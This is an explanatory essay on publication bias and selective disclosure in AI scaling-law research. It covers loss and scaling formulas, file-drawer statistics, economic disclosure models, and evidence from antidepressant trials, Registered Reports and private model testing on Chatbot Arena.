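# Publication bias and selective disclosure in industrial AI scaling research

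## Scaling laws, training runs and the ways a result can go unpublished

Publication bias is the distortion that arises when a study's result affects whether anyone publishes it. Medical researchers have studied it for decades, because a drug looks better than it is when disappointing trials go unpublished, which is known as the file drawer problem. The same bias could affect AI companies' research on scale, meaning how their models improve with more computing power and more data. Only a few companies can pay for the largest experiments, and outsiders see only the ones those companies choose to describe. Selective disclosure occurs when a company describes the experiments that went to plan and withholds the failures and plateaus, which makes progress look smoother from outside than it was.

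The experiments concern language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A model's output depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the parameters so that the model predicts a very large body of text as well as possible. The result is a base model. A training run is one complete attempt with a fixed model size, dataset and compute budget, where compute is the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes.

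### Loss

Loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token of text from outside its training data, and lower is better. It is calculated by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Greene, 2026, *Compression and Intelligence*).

Suppose a model gave the three tokens that came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With base-two logarithms, the errors are 1, 2 and 3 bits, so the loss, which is their average, is 2 bits. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a loss of about 1.33 bits. Most papers use natural logarithms and report loss in nats, and 2 bits is about 1.39 nats.

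Perplexity expresses loss on another scale. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 2², or 4, the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two as equivalent, and OpenAI calls its published loss figures log-perplexity. Both depend on the test text and on how the developer splits text into tokens, so two companies' losses are comparable only if both measured on the same text in the same units.

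### From a run ladder to a scaling law

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) points out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to choose its size and data before they start. To do that, they first train a run ladder, a set of smaller runs of increasing size. Hoffmann and colleagues' ladder at DeepMind had more than 400 models, from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Most ladders have far fewer. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found fits that used as few as four data points. Most of the fits with a reported number of points used fewer than 50.

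A scaling law is the formula that researchers fit to the ladder. Hoffmann and colleagues used this one:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which $L$ approaches as $N$ and $D$ grow. It is above zero because many sentences could continue in several ways, so no model can predict text perfectly. The term $A/N^a$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and $B/D^b$ is the loss added by limited training data. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the scale of these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

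Hoffmann and colleagues fitted $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$ to their series of training runs. For their own model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these values give a size penalty of 0.084 and a data penalty of 0.163, for a loss of 1.937. Ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens would take about a hundred times the compute and bring the loss to 1.814. That would remove about half of the loss above the floor, $E$.

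The other standard formula is older and has no floor:

$$L = \left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

$C$ is compute, $K$ is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and $\alpha$ is the exponent. This is a pure power law, so it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found an exponent of about 0.05 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Taken literally, the law implies that the loss approaches zero as compute grows. They wrote that the curve must eventually level off, since natural language is not perfectly predictable, but they saw no sign of that in their own runs.

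The two teams disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and data, but their formulas are closer than they look and differ mainly in whether they include a floor. Compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so any fixed budget has a best split, at which the two penalties keep a constant ratio. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that, at this split, the distance above the floor, $L - E$, falls as a power of compute with exponent $ab/(a+b)$. Hoffmann and colleagues' values give an exponent of 0.15, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30 percent of the remaining distance.

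Extrapolation means using the fitted curve to predict a run larger than any in the ladder. The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to runs that had used 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, and its forecast, made shortly after GPT-4's training began, came very close to the final loss. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that simple power-law fits failed for two competing model designs, one within a tenfold extrapolation and the other within a thirtyfold one. It adds that the conditions that allowed OpenAI to extrapolate much further remain unclear. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the exponent distorts a forecast more the further it extends beyond the ladder, and that having to estimate the floor as well adds to the uncertainty. Li and colleagues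 found no consensus on how far a projection stays accurate.

The GPT-4 report presents one forecast that came true but does not include the number of such forecasts OpenAI had made by then, so readers cannot calculate the success rate.

Companies draw these curves mainly for their own use, because nobody can tune a model of GPT-4's size by trial and error. Outsiders also use them. At METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimated the pace of progress from the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had released. Forecasters want the same numbers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, thanking the company for the release. The link to regulation is weaker and mostly concerns future use. Pachocki suggests that loss could inform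 shared safety standards, and Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, connects it with the European Union's AI Act. Any rules based on loss would depend on figures that the companies measured themselves.

### Six ways a result can drop out

A hypothetical company, X, does five training runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, from 1 unit up to 10,000. The losses are 2.70, 2.41, 2.20, 2.05 and 1.95, which lie on a curve that levels off toward 1.70. X could mislead outsiders about its work in at least six ways without reporting a false number.

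1. X can leave a whole study unpublished. Say it also built a ladder for a new kind of model, and the loss stopped falling after the third run. X shelves that ladder and publishes the one that worked. Readers conclude that X's designs scale, when one of two did.

2. X can drop runs from a fit. An extra run at 300 units comes out at 2.30, where the curve gives about 2.12. With that run off the plot, the remaining points hug the line and readers underestimate how often a run misses. The fitting method can have a similar effect without anyone deleting a point. Hoffmann and colleagues chose an error measure that is robust to outliers, and they report that it treated their low-compute runs as outliers.

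3. X can choose the range of sizes. Between its two smallest runs the loss falls by 11 percent, and between its two largest by 5 percent. Both figures are right. A paper that covers only the small runs gives far too rosy a forecast for the big ones. This happens in real ladders, where Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend in their own data and noted that very small models lead to different predictions from larger ones.

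4. X can choose the metric. It tests each model on loss and also on a mathematics exam. The loss improves every time, the exam score hardly moves, and X publishes the loss. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably, so a company with many tests to hand will usually have a smooth one to show. The other axis leaves room for choice as well. Kaplan and colleagues left the embedding parameters (the table that turns tokens into numbers) out of their count of model size, and said openly that this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws".

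5. X can choose the form of the curve. Suppose it has finished only its first three runs. A pure power law through the first and the third passes within 0.03 of the middle one, and Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs that differ only in their random starting point at roughly 0.02. So the three points can barely tell the two formulas apart. At a million units, though, the curve with the floor gives a loss of 1.83 and the pure power law gives 1.46, which is below anything X could ever reach. X prints the line that suits its investors.

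6. X can choose the moment of release. A run that lands on the curve goes out the same week. A run that misses waits nine months, until X has repaired the problem and can publish both together. Nothing stays hidden for good, yet on most days of the year the public record is better than the true one.

### Secrecy and selection

A company that has never publicly described some of its training runs is not necessarily misleading anybody. Withholding runs leaves outsiders with less information, but it biases what they do see only if the decision to withhold depends on the results.

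Suppose a lab has made 20 training runs, and ten came out 0.1 better than the scaling curve and ten 0.1 worse, so the curve is exactly right on average. If the lab publishes ten runs chosen at random, their average will typically be off by about 0.02, in either direction. If it publishes the ten better runs, the average will be off by 0.1 in the lab's favour. Ten runs stay hidden in both cases, so the number of hidden runs is not enough to determine how biased the published results are.

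In general, let $S$ be 1 when the company publishes a run and 0 when it does not. Then

$$\text{mean } L \text{ of published runs} - \text{mean } L \text{ of all runs} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, L)}{P(S=1)}$$

The covariance on the right measures whether publication and loss vary together, and $P(S=1)$ is the share of runs the company publishes. If publication is unrelated to loss, the covariance and the bias are both zero apart from chance, however small the published share.

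Selective disclosure can make a company look weaker than it is, because a firm that guards its best recipes as trade secrets hides good results. This is plausible, since the drawback that Pachocki names for publishing OpenAI's figures is that it "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". A disclosure rule can also seem neutral but still favor good results. A company that describes only the models it sells will usually leave out those that came out badly, because it does not usually sell them.

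Leaving runs out of a fit can also be the right thing to do. A scaling law is meant to describe the best loss attainable at each model size, and badly tuned runs obscure it. Lourie and colleagues tested this on models of 4 to 34 million parameters by varying how many hyperparameter configurations (settings such as the learning rate, which governs how far each training step moves the parameters) they tried at each size. They found no scaling law with four configurations per size and an imprecise one with 64, and the law became accurate only with 256. A researcher who follows their method discards almost every run, for a good reason that applies equally at every size. Kaplan and colleagues left one-layer networks out of their power-law fits, but they said so and still plotted the bump those networks produce, so readers can judge it.

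Excluding a run is misleading when the company would have kept it had its result fit the scaling curve, and when readers have no way of finding out. Crashed runs are harder to judge. If a power cut ends a run, the crash has nothing to do with scale and the company can fairly leave the run out. But training can also become unstable because settings that worked for small models fail for a large one, and that crash is evidence about scale. A company that labels both runs "crashed" and drops them has removed some of the evidence on whether its curve holds.

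## What file-drawer statistics and disclosure theory predict

Statisticians and economists were studying withheld results long before anyone trained a language model. Statisticians asked how far missing studies can bias an average, while economists asked when a firm withholds a result and what outsiders should conclude when it does. Both sets of ideas apply to scaling research, but the statistical ones need substantial adjustment first.

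### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the file drawer problem. Rosenthal (1979), in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results*, described an extreme case in which journals publish the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95 percent stay in the labs' file drawers.

The 5 percent comes from the usual test in psychology and medicine. A researcher starts from the null hypothesis that a treatment does nothing and calculates a Z score, the number of standard errors between the measured result and zero. If the null hypothesis is true, Z follows a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and exceeds 1.645 only 5 percent of the time. Researchers call a result above that threshold significant.

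Nobody could count the drawers, so Rosenthal turned the question around and asked how many null studies they would have to contain to undo a published finding. Take $k$ independent published studies and add up their Z scores. Under the null hypothesis the sum has variance $k$, so dividing it by $\sqrt{k}$ gives a combined Z on the same scale as a single one. Now add $X$ unpublished studies whose Z scores average zero. They leave the sum alone but raise the number of studies to $k + X$:

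$$Z_{\text{combined}} = \frac{\sum Z}{\sqrt{k + X}}$$

Setting this to 1.645 and solving for $X$ gives the fail-safe number, in which 2.706 is 1.645 squared:

$$X = \frac{\left(\sum Z\right)^2}{2.706} - k$$

For ten studies with a mean Z of 2, the Z values sum to 20 and the combined Z is 6.3. Squaring the sum gives 400, dividing by 2.706 gives about 148, and subtracting the ten published studies leaves 138. It would therefore take about 138 unpublished null studies to make the finding nonsignificant, which seems like a comfortable margin.

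The fail-safe number is much less reassuring than it sounds. Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, pointed out that the formula treats the unpublished studies as an unbiased sample, when the concern is that they are a biased one. If they are the studies with Z below 1.645, their mean Z is about −0.11, because the highest-scoring ones were published. Using −0.11 instead of zero in the ten-study example cuts the fail-safe number from 138 to about 59. If the unpublished studies were mirror images of the published ones, with a mean Z of −2, ten of them would bring the combined Z to zero.

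Scargle also worked through Rosenthal's extreme case, in which 1,000 studies test an effect that does not exist and only the 50 that reach statistical significance are published, with an average Z of 2.06. Pooling those 50 gives odds of about 1 in 10⁴⁸ of getting such a result by chance. By the fail-safe formula, it would take about 3,900 hidden studies to account for the finding, a number a reader would reasonably dismiss as absurd. Yet the finding came entirely from leaving 950 studies unpublished.

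### Selection functions, funnels and forking paths

A better approach is to model the filter itself. A selection function, $S(Z)$, gives the probability that a study with a given result reaches the literature. Rosenthal's extreme case is a selection function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1.645, and real filters are probably gentler. Suppose journals take every significant study and half of the rest. From 1,000 studies of a nonexistent effect, 525 come out and 475 stay in the drawer. The published average is only about 0.10, but across 525 studies that makes a combined Z of 2.25, which is comfortably significant. So the drawer can be smaller than the literature and still turn nothing into something. Ten studies filtered the same way would have a combined Z of about 0.3, so mild selection does its damage when someone pools a lot of studies. (Scargle's printed formula for this case divides by too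 small a total. It puts the average at 1.03, which makes mild selection look about ten times worse than it is.)

Scargle cites models of this sort by Iyengar and Greenhouse (1988) and Hedges (1992). The statistician assumes a general shape for the filter, then estimates the filter and the true effect together from the published results. A shortage of weak results could mean a strict filter or a strong effect, and only the assumed shape distinguishes them. Scargle doubts that anyone can know the real filter, and uses such models only to see how much harm a plausible one could do.

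Funnel plots need fewer assumptions. They plot each study's estimated effect against its precision. Large studies cluster near the true value and small ones scatter widely on both sides, forming a funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, one of the wide corners is empty. The method is less reliable when studies measure different things, because the asymmetry may then have a cause other than missing studies.

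Funnel plots are a poor test for publication bias in scaling-law research because they need many estimates of one quantity that differ mainly in precision. Published scaling exponents measure different quantities, with some describing the whole loss and others the loss above a floor, so a plot of them could look lopsided or symmetrical regardless of what companies had hidden.

In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis extended the argument from single findings to whole fields in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their studies detect 80 percent of the true effects and wrongly report an effect for 5 percent of the false hypotheses. That gives 80 correct findings and 45 false ones, so 36 percent of the positive findings are wrong. If the researchers also report a fifth of their negative results as positive, the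 correct findings rise to 84 and the false ones to 216, so 72 percent are wrong. These inputs are guesses, and Jager and Leek later estimated from biomedical data that the false share in that field was nearer 14 percent. Ioannidis also listed conditions that raise the share, including financial interests, flexible methods and many teams racing in a hot field, all of which are present in AI research.

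Flexible methods can mislead even when no results go unpublished. Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this "the garden of forking paths" in 2013. A researcher looks at the data, makes a sensible choice at each step of the analysis, and reports the single result. With different data, the researcher would have made different but equally sensible choices. The reported result therefore had many more chances to look good than the paper shows, even though the researcher did only one analysis and hid nothing.

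This applies almost unchanged to scaling research. Company X must decide whether to keep its smallest run, whether to fit a floor, which measure of scale to plot and how to treat outliers. With two options each, those four choices give sixteen possible curves from one set of training runs, and the paper shows one of them. Fitting the others takes no extra training, so compute budgets limit how many runs anyone can hide but not how many curves.

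### What selection can distort when noise is low

Much of this machinery was built to address the concern, shared by Rosenthal, Scargle and Ioannidis, that a reported effect may not exist. Nobody doubts that larger models trained on more data have lower loss. The evidence is overwhelming because loss is measured with very little noise. If the figure of roughly 0.02 that Kaplan and colleagues gave for variation between otherwise identical runs is a standard deviation, then the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 0.03. X's first tenfold step in compute lowered the loss by 0.29, which gives a Z of about 10 from a single comparison. Even its last step, which lowered the loss by 0.10, has a Z of 3.5.

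Low noise also limits what a company can gain from luck. If it trained the same model 20 times and published only the best run, it would typically report a loss about 0.04 below the average, at twenty times the cost. In psychology, where noise is often as large as the effect, the same practice could produce a finding where there is no real effect. This is a good reason not to apply the file-drawer model unchanged to scaling research, and it rules out the idea that scaling laws themselves are an artefact of publication.

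It does not protect the slope of the curve, or the place where the curve bends. These depend on which sizes a company publishes and on the formula it fits, and neither has much to do with noise. Suppose the true loss is

$$L = 1 + C^{-0.3}$$

so that the floor is 1. A company publishes its runs at 1 and 10 units of compute and draws a pure power law through them.

| Compute | True loss | Power law through the first two runs | Error |
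|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The line has two parameters, so it fits the two published runs exactly, but it drops below the floor at about 260 units. Both published losses are accurate, and neither was the result of luck.

A third run, at 100 units, would expose the error because it would miss the line by 0.12, about six times the run-to-run noise. A company that had made this run and withheld it would therefore have concealed the error by withholding a single result. The fail-safe number for ten modest psychology studies was 138, but the equivalent here is 1, because this run is more informative than a single null study.

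The exponent also depends on the range of runs published. The runs at 1 and 10 alone give an exponent of 0.125, while those at 100 and 1,000 alone give 0.046.

Fitting a formula with a floor helps, but the fitted floor is sensitive to small changes in the losses. Solving for the three constants exactly from runs at 1, 10 and 100 units gives the correct floor of 1.00 when the third loss is 1.25. If chance makes that loss 1.23, the fitted floor falls to 0.91, and if it makes it 1.27, the floor rises to 1.07. The forecast for 1,000 units varies much less between these two cases, from 1.08 to 1.16. A company that trained its largest model three times and published the best result would typically lower its reported loss by a little under 0.02, so even in a low-noise field it could noticeably shift the apparent limit of its method. Longer ladders of runs reduce this problem but do not remove it,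 because the largest run always provides the most information about the bend in the curve, and there is usually only one such run.

No statistical test on two published runs can reveal a third that went unpublished. An outsider can instead consider what incentives the company might have had to withhold it.

### Why silence should unravel

Disclosure theory in economics starts from the result that withholding information should not help the person who holds it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modelled a salesman who has data about a product that the buyer lacks. The salesman can conceal any of the data but cannot misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or because the law forbids false advertising. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is to assume that anything withheld is very bad, and the salesman's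 best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this result unravelling, and the other standard source for it is Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

Suppose everyone knows that a company has finished a large run. The result is worth between 0 and 100 points to investors, with every value equally likely, and only the company knows which. If no company published its result, investors would value each one at the average, 50. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Once those companies publish, the silent ones average 25, so every company above 25 publishes as well. Investors then value a silent company at 12.5, and the process continues until only a company with the worst possible result has nothing to gain by publishing.

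Vague disclosure does not help a company either. If it announces a loss "below 1.3", a sceptical reader will infer that the loss was 1.3, because the company would have named a lower number if it had one.

If AI companies were in this position, the missing run at 100 units would be harmless. Readers would assume that it had missed the line badly, and a company whose run had landed on the line would publish it to prove them wrong. A reader who takes silence as neutral is therefore making a mistake that a rational buyer would not. But two of the conditions this argument depends on fail for AI companies.

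### Two reasons why it does not

The first condition is that outsiders know there is something to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but leave future earnings unchanged. Its best-known answer is that investors may not know whether the manager has any information. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this point. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether managers have no news or bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and look the same as a manager with no news.

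The same 100-point example shows how much cover this gives. Let $q$ be the probability that a company has a result at all, and suppose that investors value a company without one at 50. There is a threshold, $t$, at which a company is indifferent between publishing and keeping quiet, and it equals the average value of a silent company:

$$t = \frac{q \cdot \frac{t}{100} \cdot \frac{t}{2} + (1-q) \cdot 50}{q \cdot \frac{t}{100} + (1-q)}$$

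The numerator combines companies hiding a result below $t$, whose results average $t/2$, with companies that have no result. The denominator counts both groups. If $q$ is 0.5, the threshold is about 41, so companies hide about two-fifths of all results. The threshold falls to about 24 if $q$ is 0.9 and about 9 if $q$ is 0.99. Unravelling is complete only when outsiders are certain that a company has a result.

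For AI companies $q$ is often well below 1. Outsiders can sometimes guess from a new data centre that a company has done a large run, but they cannot see a shelved ladder of small runs, and a run abandoned halfway may leave no public trace. If companies had to announce every large run before it started, $q$ for those runs would be 1, and in this model investors' suspicion would push companies to disclose the results without a rule requiring them to publish losses. Scargle similarly recommends registries of planned studies, because they would bring the probability of publication close to 1.

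The second condition is that disclosure is free. Verrecchia's 1983 model, which *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) compares with alternatives, gives the firm a fixed cost whenever it discloses. The cost might be an auditor's fee, but Verrecchia finds the case of information that competitors can use most compelling. If publishing costs 10 points, a company with a result of 20 nets 10 by publishing, which is the average value of companies with results between 0 and 20. Every company below 20 therefore keeps quiet, and in this example the threshold is always twice the cost. Investors know that silent companies have weaker results and mark them down, but the companies still prefer silence because publishing would cost them more than the markdown.

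In both of these models the hidden results are the weak ones, so the published record is too favorable. That doesn't settle the direction of the bias for an AI company, because publishing an excellent training method helps its rivals far more than publishing a mediocre one.

### When firms hide their good results

In Wagenhofer's (1990) model, a firm faces a rival as well as investors. The rival takes some hostile action, such as entering the firm's market, if it believes that the firm's value is above a certain level. *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent* (Suijs, 1999) describes this model alongside Verrecchia's and then combines the two.

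Suppose that level is 70 and the hostile action costs the firm 50 points. One stable outcome is that companies publish results between 40 and 70 and above 90, and hide the rest. Publishing a result between 70 and 90 would provoke the rival and leave the company with between 20 and 40 points. Silence is worth 40, because companies with bad results are silent too and the rival cannot tell the two groups apart. Publishing a result above 90 leaves the company with more than 40 points even after the hostile action. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome in Wagenhofer's model, so the theory permits this pattern but does not require it.

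The published record in that example averages 65 when the true average is 50, so it still overstates results even though good ones are missing. Adding a fixed cost of publishing can reverse this bias. Suijs shows that, when the rival's action is costly enough, companies may disclose their bad results and hide only a band of fairly good ones. With a trigger of 60, a hostile action costing 80 and a publishing cost of 10, companies hide results between 60 and 80 and publish the rest. The published average is then 45, below the true average. Weak companies pay to publish because it shows the rival that they are not worth attacking.

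*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) describes the closest analogue to an AI company, a firm that may have found a cheaper way to make a product that a competitor also sells. If the firm reveals the discovery, the competitor learns that its rival is efficient and cuts its own output, which helps the innovator. But the competitor also learns part of the technique and can use it to lower its own costs. Jansen calls the share that leaks $\kappa$, where 0 means that the competitor can copy nothing and 1 means that it can copy everything.

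The result depends on $\kappa$ and on $p$, the probability that the firm has made a discovery. The firm always reveals a discovery when $\kappa$ is below $(1-p)/2$ and always hides it when $\kappa$ is above one half. Between these values, it may reveal, hide, or mix the two. If $p$ is 0.5, the firm reveals a discovery when less than a quarter of the gain would leak and hides it when more than half would. A firm without a discovery never has a reason to say so. So when copying is easy, the firm is silent whether or not it has a discovery, and the competitor cannot infer failure from silence.

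Jansen's firm must reveal the whole discovery or none of it, but an AI company can publish the loss a model reached without publishing how it got there. If it publishes only the loss, rivals learn that something worked but get little they can copy, so $\kappa$ is small. If it also publishes the data mixture, the model's design and the training settings, rivals can get most of the gain, so $\kappa$ is large.

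These models are stylized, and Verrecchia acknowledges that their results are very sensitive to the assumptions, including whether firms compete on price or on quantity. Most of the early models also assume that managers want to raise the firm's value today even if doing so harms the firm later, which fits a company about to raise money better than it fits others. There is some evidence that people behave as the models predict. In a laboratory experiment, Jansen and Pollak (2015), *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, found that subjects playing rival firms often disclosed selectively. But a laboratory game differs greatly from a decision about a training run, and I would put more weight on the incentives than on any particular threshold.

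The models mostly predict that companies will publish good loss figures and withhold bad ones. Publishing a good figure benefits the company and reveals little, and if the company withholds a bad one, outsiders can't be sure the run ever happened. Curves made from the published figures should therefore tend to look smoother and steeper than the company's full record.

Companies have the opposite incentive with recipes, which is to withhold the best ones, so the scaling laws that outsiders fit to open papers describe methods that are weaker or older than the best in use. Verrecchia notes that the harm from helping competitors fades with time, which would lead companies to publish a recipe once it no longer matters. A company can therefore look better than it is in its announcements and worse than it is in its papers, and theory alone does not determine which error is larger.

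## What was found where hidden results could be counted

To measure how much selective disclosure distorts a record, researchers need to know the total number of attempts behind the published results. They rarely do, because the people who know about the unpublished attempts are usually the ones who chose not to publish them. Drug trials, psychology and AI leaderboards are partial exceptions, where researchers found a way to count the hidden results or to compare the published literature with studies whose results were much harder to hide.

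### Antidepressants at the regulator and in the journals

A drug company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must specify in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data, then submit the results, including raw data that FDA statisticians analyse again. The company therefore cannot drop a disappointing trial or switch to a better-looking outcome in the FDA's files, though it could do both in a medical journal.

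In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared FDA records with journal publications for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2004. The records covered 74 placebo-controlled trials with 12,564 patients. The researchers searched the journals for each trial, and when they found nothing, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter, whether it had published the results.

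| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published, matching the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94 percent) looked like successes, while the FDA counted 38 successes among 74 trials (51 percent).

Journals published eleven trials as successes although the FDA disagreed. Nine of these articles omitted the outcome that the company had specified in advance, and the other two made it secondary to a more favorable one. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which covers these 74 trials and 31 newer ones, concludes that nobody could have detected such switches without the FDA's reviews.

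The drugs also looked more effective in the journals than they did in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues found that the gap between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, which is 32 percent larger. For individual drugs, the inflation ranged from 11 to 69 percent. When they used the FDA's data but included only the published trials, the gap was 0.37. So missing trials account for roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference, and the way journal articles reported the remaining trials accounts for roughly 0.04.

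When Turner and colleagues pooled every trial, all 12 drugs still beat placebo, but by less than the published literature had suggested.

Chance probably explains much of why drugs that work failed in half their trials. A typical trial had about 150 patients, which gives the measured effect a standard error of about 0.16. If the true effect is 0.31, slightly under half of such trials will reach statistical significance. The companies therefore had many genuine failures to leave out. The published and unpublished trials were about the same size (medians of 153 and 146 patients), so a funnel plot, which works best when the missing studies are mostly small, would have been little help.

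The study covers the benefits of one class of drugs but not their side effects. Turner and colleagues excluded articles that combined several trials, so a few trials they counted as unpublished had appeared in some form. They also could not tell whether companies had held results back or journals had turned them down.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) checked whether reporting had improved in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, which examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. By then the leading medical journals had made registration a condition of publication, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials publicly. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals. Of the other 15, seven (47 percent) appeared with an accurate account of the result, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs,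 on a slightly revised count.

The inflation fell from 0.10 to 0.05. That slightly overstates the improvement, because the newer drugs had a smaller effect, 0.24. The journals still exaggerated it by about a fifth. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, the inflation disappeared. They think the new rules played a major role but note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought the same improvement without them.

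### Registered Reports in psychology

Psychology has no equivalent of the FDA's files, but some of its journals offer Registered Reports, a format that removes most of the opportunity to select results. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan for review, and the journal decides whether to publish the study before the researchers have results.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared all 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The first hypothesis in each paper held up in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

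This comparison between two literatures doesn't include a count of unpublished studies, so any estimate of their number depends on assumptions. If ordinary psychologists' hypotheses are also right 44 percent of the time, and they publish every success, the 146 successes in the ordinary sample would imply about 332 studies, of which 186 failed. Only six failures are in the sample, so psychologists would have had to hide 97 percent of their failures.

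That seems too high. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues of social-science experiments with US National Science Foundation funding. Researchers had never written up about two-thirds of the null results. If that share holds for psychology in general, it still leaves much of the gap unexplained.

Some of the rest probably comes from flexible analysis, which Gelman and Loken described. The two groups may also have tested different kinds of hypotheses. A researcher who doubts an idea, or wants to recheck someone else's finding, has good reason to choose a format that guarantees publication whatever the result, and such hypotheses will fail more often. Scheel and colleagues say only that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both are a plausible factor.

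The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes preliminary findings that the format improves quality. This is evidence against another possibility, that Registered Reports are worse studies that miss real effects, although a rigorous study can still be too small to detect an effect.

Franco and colleagues found that researchers do much of the selection before any editor sees a manuscript. This may matter more for AI companies than the 96 and 44 percent figures. A company that publishes on its own website bypasses journal editors, but that alone is no reason to expect less selection.

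### Twenty-seven private models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site converts millions of votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 50 points should win about 57 percent of their contests, and a model that leads by 10 points should win about 51 percent.

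Companies could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under code names, without making every score public. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried to count these tests. Between January and March 2025, they collected about 5,900 contests and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. Most answered. On the main leaderboard, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4, along with ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta's total was 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private variants from academic labs. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then made one model public, which took second place.

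Choosing the best of several noisy scores inflates the result, even if all the models are equally good:

1. Each variant has a true score, the one it would get from unlimited votes. Its measured score also depends on luck, such as which visitors happened to vote on it. After 3,000 votes, the typical error is about 6.3 points.
2. If a company tests one variant, luck is as likely to hurt as to help. On average the measured score is right.
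3. If it tests two identical variants and keeps the higher score, luck has to hurt both for the published figure to be too low. That happens only a quarter of the time. On average the published score is 3.6 points too high.
4. With more variants, it becomes likelier that at least one was very lucky. The average excess is about 10 points for ten identical variants, 13 for 27 and 14 for 50.

Singh and colleagues prove that this happens whatever the shape of the noise. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that one variant scores below $x$, and let $\mu$ be the average score of a single variant. All $N$ independent variants score below $x$ with probability $F(x)^N$, so

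$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] - \mu = \int \left(F(x) - F(x)^N\right) dx$$

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when raised to a power above 1. The integral is therefore positive whenever there is any noise and $N$ is at least 2.

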